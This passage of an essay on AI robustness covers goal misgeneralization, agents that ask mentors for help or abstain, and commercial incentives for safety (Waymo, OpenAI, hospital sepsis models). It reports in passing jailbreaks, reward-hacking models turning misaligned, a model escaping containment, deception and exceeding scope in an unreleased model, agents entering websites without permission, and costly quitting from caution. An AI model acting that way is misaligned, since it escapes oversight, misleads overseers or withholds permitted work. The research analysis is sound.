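More varied training can prevent the failure, but only if it varies the relevant feature. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to go for coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth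 of each level. More variety was needed in a maze game, where an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the corner until the area where cheese could appear was quite large.

Developers could vary the coin's position because they knew it might move, but they can't do the same for a social change that nobody expects. The method in *CoinRun* requires less foresight. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about reward there, and learned to seek the coin. After a social change, developers often have similar data from the new conditions before they know the outcomes, as the lender did while it waited for repayments.

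Training in stages complicates matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and the other 96 had one target followed by another. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

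P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had not used to calculate them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had given them no reason to.

Agents also continued to prefer features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, agents learned much less about the second target's new features. If larger systems behave similarly, retraining after a change in the law could leave part of the old goal in place, especially where the old and new rules agree on most cases. The *Value Drifts* experiments on language models are consistent with this, since later training barely changed the models' stances.

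It is hard to guess which feature an agent will follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Yet when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences well from its training history, even for kinds of training the model had not seen, but so far it covers only small agents in mazes.

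### Asking for help in CoinRun

Plaut's research programme assumes that agents will sometimes learn the wrong goal, and aims to make them ask for help before they act on it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved. The mentor was an expert agent trained on such levels.

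The ordinary agent asked for the mentor's next move whenever a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold. Five of the measures used the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible actions. For example, it might ask when even its most probable action had a low probability. The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training examples. They applied it to both the image on the screen and the agent's internal representation of it.

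Every method for deciding when to ask the mentor for help did better than never asking, but none did better than asking at random. With the measures based on action probabilities, the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the mentor could probably step in earlier.

To find out why the detectors failed, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the moved-coin levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program given the screen image had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation had it ask less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), because it had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often lay. The agent's representation seems not to have included the coin,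 presumably because the wall had always been enough to locate the reward.

The same thing could happen to a system that learns from social data. If recent travel never affected a diagnosis in a hospital's old records, a model trained on them might learn to ignore travel. If a new disease then made travel important, a detector that relied on the model's internal representation would miss the change, because that representation would contain no information about travel.

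Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The two best methods were simple. One asked when even the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other asked with a small fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

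Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works because a level lasts longer when the agent is stuck. At a hypothetical 0.5% per step, the agent has a 22% chance of asking within 50 steps and a 92% chance within 500. An agent that collects the coin quickly therefore seldom asks, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly will. But Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal had been dangerous, the request would have come too late.

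*YRC-Bench* (2025), which tests ways for agents to hand control to an expert in several environments, likewise reports that handing over at random often works as well as complex methods, or better. Methods that learned from raw observations of the surroundings also did better than those that used only the agent's internal representation.

### Language models on risky tasks

Plaut knew of no demonstration of goal misgeneralization outside video games and no systematic study of it in language models. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish a model's training text, so outsiders can't tell which situations are new to it. Another is that a situation missing from the later safety training may be common in the earlier text.

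The evidence on whether safety training carries over is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Models that normally refuse harmful requests can comply when an attacker rewords them. Plaut counts this as a distribution shift, though the cause is an attacker rather than social change. Brown and Young cite several studies in which further training on new objectives led to unexpected and often worrying behaviour. In one, by Taylor and colleagues, models that learned to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks became misaligned more generally. An update meant to adapt a model to one social change could, in principle, affect its behaviour elsewhere.

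Models can also act less safely when they use tools than their conversation would suggest. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools for bank accounts, health records, door locks and other systems. The user's request was harmless but left out something important. For example, a user might ask an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a house without specifying which Alice Smith. Another language model scored the safety of each attempt from 0 to 3, and the average with ordinary instructions was only 0.78. The simulation is designed to provoke failures, so this score doesn't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

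The researchers then added one of two instructions. The shorter one told the agent it could quit at any time and raised safety by 0.17 on average. The longer one told it it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the effect of the longer instruction on half of the models.

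| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

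For the models that responded most, the average understates how much helpfulness they lost by being cautious. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, and most of them rarely quit.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of its tasks but was hardly less helpful by this measure. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But every task had a built-in risk, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would make an agent quit a safe task. Plaut adds that the gain may come partly from mentioning safety at all, since the researchers did not test a safety instruction without the option to quit. GPT-5 was the safest model without the instruction and seldom quit when given it, so newer models may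 need such an instruction less.

An agent told to quit when unsure has to recognize that it is unsure. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions to see whether the probability a model gives its answer helps predict whether the answer is correct. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are correct. Models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, however capable they were. But their more probable answers were more often correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models.

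Instructing a model to quit when uncertain helps when a question is hard, but Elbadry and colleagues' results suggest that it helps little when the facts have changed since the model's training cutoff. The model could therefore still apply an outdated rule with confidence.

### A guarantee with a mentor

Plaut's theoretical work asks what an agent would need in order to avoid catastrophe for certain, or nearly so. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an agent meets a situation xₜ at each of T steps and either takes an action yₜ or asks a mentor what to do. Let μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) be the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

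R_T = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here π(x) is the action the mentor would take in situation x. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as T grows. This aim is stricter than Christiano's low-stakes standard, which covers only the average.

An agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe while asking its mentor for help less and less often. In some worlds it is almost certain to cause one, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions and gives each its own correct action, so advice about one region doesn't help in another, and the agent has to guess wherever it has not asked.

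The positive result needs further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Advice must also carry over between similar situations:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

In words, if the agent is in situation x but follows the advice for situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. The agent can then follow a standard learning algorithm most of the time, which keeps mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, it checks before acting whether the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor recommended the same action is too far away.

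Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions close off later options. In their bound, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If every constant is set to 1, an agent with n = 1 asks on about 3% of a million steps. With n = 10 it asks on about 53%, and would need 10²² steps to get down to 10%. Real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, although an agent that started with training data, instead of no knowledge at all, might need to ask much less.

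The theory suits social change in which the mix of cases drifts slowly and the right answers stay the same, because the agent asks for advice again whenever a situation is too different from those it has had advice on. But the bound on the number of questions grows with the spread of situations the agent has met, raised to the power n. With n = 10, doubling the spread multiplies that part of the bound by 1,024. If society keeps producing new kinds of situations at a steady pace, the theorem no longer guarantees that questions will become rare.

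Concept drift is harder to handle because the theorem assumes that the mentor's policy never changes. After the new income law takes effect, a gig worker's file looks exactly as it did before, so the distance check classifies it as familiar. The lender could add the current law to each case's description, but only if it knew that the law mattered.

The algorithm also asks some questions at random, and these could expose a change that no detector of unfamiliar inputs would find. Suppose the lender's system handles 1,000 files a day and sends a random 1% to an expert, and the law has changed the right answer for a fifth of all files. There is an 89% chance that at least one of the day's ten questions concerns an affected file. If the law affects only one file in a thousand, that chance is 1%, and it takes about 100 days on average for the expert to be asked about an affected file.

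### A guarantee without a mentor

When no mentor is available, an agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models an agent with a policy that works well in training conditions. At each step, the agent either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have done.

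The key assumption is again that similar situations have similar results. If following the policy is beneficial in training conditions and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, nearby situations can't be disastrous. The algorithm sets a trusted region around the training conditions and divides it into small boxes. The agent acts in each box until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm, and it always abstains outside the region. The region's radius is ln T, where T is the number of steps in the run. A million steps gives a radius of about 13.8 units, and longer runs let the agent explore farther from the training conditions.

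Liaw and Plaut proved that the agent's average shortfall, compared with always making the better choice, approaches zero. Their proof assumes that every situation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which excludes social change. They also proved that no algorithm can succeed if every situation is far from the training conditions. As society moved further from those conditions, this agent would abstain more often, which might be safe but would eventually make it useless.

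The model's catastrophes are also less final than extinction, because any loss, however large, becomes small by comparison over a long enough run. Abstaining may not be harmless in practice. If a recession made every bank's lending model abstain at once, the abstentions themselves would cut off lending.

### Supervisors, and systems that should ask them

One objection to having agents ask for help is that too few people will be available to answer. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead companies to deploy them unsupervised anyway. This is one reason to study agents that act cautiously on their own.

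Social change makes the shortage of supervisors worse because many AI systems face unfamiliar cases at the same time. Suppose AI agents handle a million cases a day and ask about 0.1% of them, and their supervisors can answer 1,000 questions a day. If a new law makes 5% of cases unfamiliar and the agents ask about each one, the supervisors would get 50,000 questions a day. They would fall behind just when their answers mattered most, unless the agents could apply one answer to many similar cases.

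A misaligned system might also hide its uncertainty to avoid being corrected. Plaut accepts this, and says that the method is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch misaligned systems after release. The training aims to make an agent unsure of its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask. But training might fail to produce that uncertainty, just as it failed to produce the goal of reaching the coin. An agent could learn to ask only in the kinds of situation where asking was rewarded in training. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin without asking because nothing in its internal representation marked the coin as important, not because it had a motive to hide anything.

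A supervisor may understand the new conditions no better than the system does. In the CoinRun experiments, the mentor had trained on levels with moved coins, so it was already an expert in the new conditions. *YRC-Bench* acknowledges that its simulated experts may not capture human supervisors' biases or how much they vary. Nobody can train a human supervisor on a future society, though some changes are easier to learn about than others. Lawyers can study a new law before it takes effect, while doctors facing a new disease may need months to learn how to treat it. There may be no experts on the moral questions that worry Dai.

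The theorems do not remove this problem, because they measure the agent against its mentor. As in Critch's calculation, a mentor's small risk at each step adds up over many steps, and an agent with no regret would do just as badly. Plaut and colleagues therefore say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that applications without one may be better avoided. An application can also have such a mentor at first and lose it later, as when the nurses who remember a hospital's paper system retire.

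## Whether commercial pressure supplies enough robustness

Companies pay for retraining, monitoring and reliable human supervisors only as far as they have reason to. Critch thinks commercial pressure gives them plenty of reason, which is partly why he gives robustness research a low rating. That seems right for products whose customers leave as soon as quality drops. It is less clear that companies have enough reason to prevent failures that are rare, slow to appear or harmful mainly to people who never bought the product.

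### What a seller has reason to prevent

Suppose a failure has probability p of happening in a given year and would cause harm H. Preventing it is worth about pH a year to society, but the seller saves only the part of that amount it would have had to pay, and that saving is worth less if the payment would have come years later.

The table lists four hypothetical failures. Each causes an average of $1 million in harm a year, and the seller could prevent each one for $200,000 a year.

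| Failure | Yearly cost to the seller | Worth preventing for the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent: a 50% chance each year of $2 million in harm, of which the seller pays 90% | $900,000 | Yes |
| Rare: a 0.1% chance each year of $1 billion in harm, when the seller owns only $50 million | $50,000 | No |
| Slow: $1 million in harm each year, which the seller pays for ten years later and discounts at 20% a year | $162,000 | No |
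| Borne by others: $1 million in harm each year, of which the seller pays 10% | $100,000 | No |

Society would gain $800,000 a year from each of the four fixes, but the seller buys only one. Courts and regulators can make the seller pay for more of the harm, but this works badly for the rare failure because a company that owns $50 million can't pay $1 billion.

The seller in the table knows the probabilities, but real sellers and their customers often have no figure for the probability of an extreme event, because past records contain no example of one. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2021 that incentives make systems partly robust, but that companies tend to have no incentive to design for extreme events outside their past experience.

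Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that large losses are enough to deter shortcuts. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed with unsafe design choices to keep pace with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The crashes were highly visible and cost Boeing billions of dollars, but neither the prospect of such losses nor regulation had prevented the unsafe design. Hendrycks and colleagues say that strong safety rules almost always come after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or fear of foreign competitors can block them.

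The Boeing case is more about competition than changing conditions, so it supports only half of the argument. But Critch's rating does not account for one consequence of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues expect safety research to make safe systems cheaper to build. If research cut the price of each fix in the table from $200,000 to $40,000 a year, the seller would buy all four. The first failure would be no rarer, because the seller was already preventing it, so the whole benefit would come from preventing failures that commercial pressure had neglected.

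### Driverless cars on freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has a strong incentive to avoid crashes, and its average record is very good. The company reports that over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The first figure amounts to 841 fewer crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 185 for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles.

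On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

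The safety record and the ban are compatible, because poor performance in rare conditions can have little effect on an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, and Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Their overall crash rate would be only about 1% higher than if closures were no more dangerous than other roads, so an 82% reduction would become 81.8%.

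Road works are a small, everyday kind of distribution shift, since a lane that was safe yesterday may be closed tonight. Waymo's cars began to meet more of these closures with passengers aboard when the company opened freeway rides to the Californian public in November 2025. Incidents at closures in May 2026 led to a restriction and a nationwide pause. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. By November its cars were driving into closures again, although the earlier incidents had made the problem foreseeable.

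This is awkward for the claim that companies will take care of robustness. The failure was visible, Waymo knew about it, and it had already cost the company months of freeway business. On the reasoning of the table, this is where commercial pressure should work best. It did produce a response, but the response was inadequate. A company can want a fix and still not know how to make one that holds, and in that case research is what it lacks. (The corrections may have helped somewhat. Nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after.)

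The pressure was also only partly commercial. Without injuries or collisions, a wrong turn into a construction site might have cost Waymo very little money, but it became expensive because California can withdraw a permit.

The case is mixed evidence on the two release models. Freeways make trips faster but expose the cars to harder conditions, so opening them looks like Christiano's trade-off between reliability and speed. Critch could reply that Waymo drove on freeways for years before it let the public ride there, as a company waiting to reach a fixed level would. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing Waymo's internal tests. California's condition for lifting the ban is a fixed threshold. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, however good their record on city streets. But a regulator set that threshold,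 and could raise it if research made a higher one achievable.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the crash figures also warrant caution because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. The 270 million miles were driven by a mixture of versions, some of which no longer exist. Reimer also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. At a constant crash rate, ten times as many miles bring ten times as many crashes, so the public may accept a level of safety from a small fleet but not from a larger one.

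### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

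A "bar" suggests Critch's fixed threshold, while "balance" suggests Christiano's trade-off. The decision itself fits both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases a model with a reliability of 70 and a capability of 60, then rejects a successor with a reliability of 60 and a capability of 75. A minimum reliability of 65 would explain both decisions. So would a weighted sum, provided that the 10 points of lost reliability count for more than the 15 points of added capability:

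10w > 15(1 − w), so w > 0.6.

Here w is again the weight on reliability, so a rejection of this kind sets a lower limit on w. Neither Critch nor Christiano could supply a value for it. If w is above 0.6, research that adds 10 points of reliability gives the public a system less than 4 points better, and Critch would be closer to the truth. Applying this to OpenAI would require comparable scores for both models and a release standard that had stayed the same between them.

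OpenAI's standard had changed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the most serious level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's rules. The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

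A company that accepts such costs is clearly willing to pay for some safety. But it raised its standard after failures that outsiders could see, as the table predicts, and it could lower the standard again. In *updating our preparedness framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The rules have been under revision since August 2026, and the clause may not survive. As written, it makes the threshold depend partly on the least careful competitor, unlike in Critch's model or Christiano's.

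It is unclear how much revenue OpenAI gave up. A day after the announcement, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) described another new model that the company could sell in the meantime, and a later Astra model came out in November. OpenAI says that pausing its training hurt its competitive position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company now wants all leading developers to accept shared limits, because a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. That is close to an admission that the market alone does not reward caution enough, although a company that wanted its rivals to slow down would say the same thing.

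Law also accounts for some of the caution. OpenAI has published a governance framework explaining how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield calls for governments to set enforceable limits and says that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change there is. Outside checks are still weak. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

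The shelving also concerned behaviour in today's tests, not robustness to later changes in society. Earlier, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for an older model run without its usual safeguards. Yet the next version in the series was held back partly because it went beyond its instructions. The new version may have been worse, or OpenAI may have tested it more widely. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place.

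Another of the experts, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But a carmaker can test brakes on the roads its customers use. AI agents are harder to test, in part because their behaviour in groups can depend on the size of the group, as Baronchelli's research found. A test of each agent alone may miss this behaviour, and the harm would fall on people who were not customers of any of the companies involved.

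### Hospitals and drifting models

American hospitals buy many of their predictive models from the companies that supply their patient records software, so an error has different consequences for the seller, the hospital and the patient.

A widely used model from the software company Epic warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and the model was raising false alarms. Nurses and doctors had to respond to every alarm, so they noticed the failure quickly and the hospital acted.

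The same model also missed many sepsis cases, a less noticeable fault. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the same hospital in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. At the alarm level they studied, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all patients. It scored 63 on a scale where guessing scores 50, compared with 76 to 83 in Epic's own documents. A missed case produces no alarm for anyone to complain about. The hospital learned how many there were because researchers went back through its records, and most hospitals have no such team.

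Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. In the following year's survey, about four in five reported some evaluation or monitoring after a model went into use. That is encouraging, but "some monitoring" could range from a weekly statistical test to one meeting a year, and a survey can't show whether any hospital would have caught the missed sepsis cases.

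Regulators have paid more attention to updates than to declining performance. In guidance completed in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration explained how manufacturers can get future changes to a device approved in advance by specifying the changes and how they will test them, which removes one obstacle to retraining. A draft from January 2025 recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers also plan to monitor performance after release. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a model that catches slightly fewer cases each year may never produce an event that anybody recognizes as reportable. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

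The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Organizations that use the systems must monitor them and report risks to the provider. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

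Both release models assume that the company knows how reliable its system is and decides accordingly, so neither describes the sepsis case well. There, the reliability reported in the seller's documents differed greatly from the reliability at the hospital, and changes after the sale mattered as much as the original decision. Research that made a model's accuracy easy to check on local patients could improve care without altering any release date. The sepsis case also suits such research because a hospital, unlike the lender, eventually learns every patient's outcome.

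### Critch's forecast for 2030

Critch expected the neglect of robustness to fall from 3/10 in 2020 to 1/10 in 2030. If the decline were linear, the score would now be about 1.8. His scores are subjective, so no measurement can confirm or refute that figure, but the evidence since 2020 supports it much better for some kinds of failure than for others.

Commercial pressure seems roughly enough to handle ordinary drift. Researchers have found affordable ways to update a language model without erasing what it knew, and some newer models respond sensibly to unfamiliar papers that older ones called fake. Companies sell these improvements, so they have good reason to keep paying for them. Hospital models are further behind, though the main obstacle seems to be that nobody checks them often enough.

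The forecast looks much too optimistic for rare or unprecedented situations. Elaborate methods for deciding when an agent should ask for help still do little better than asking at random. Waymo had ample money and a clear description of its fault with construction closures, but did not reliably fix it between May and November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls a full evidence-based argument for a model's safety an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

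Neglect, in Critch's sense, also depends on how much robustness society needs, and that need has grown. In 2020, few AI systems operated for long without human supervision. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, and AI agents have entered government websites without permission. Robustness research can gain money and researchers every year and still fall further behind if companies delegate work to AI systems faster than anyone learns how to make those systems safe in unfamiliar conditions.
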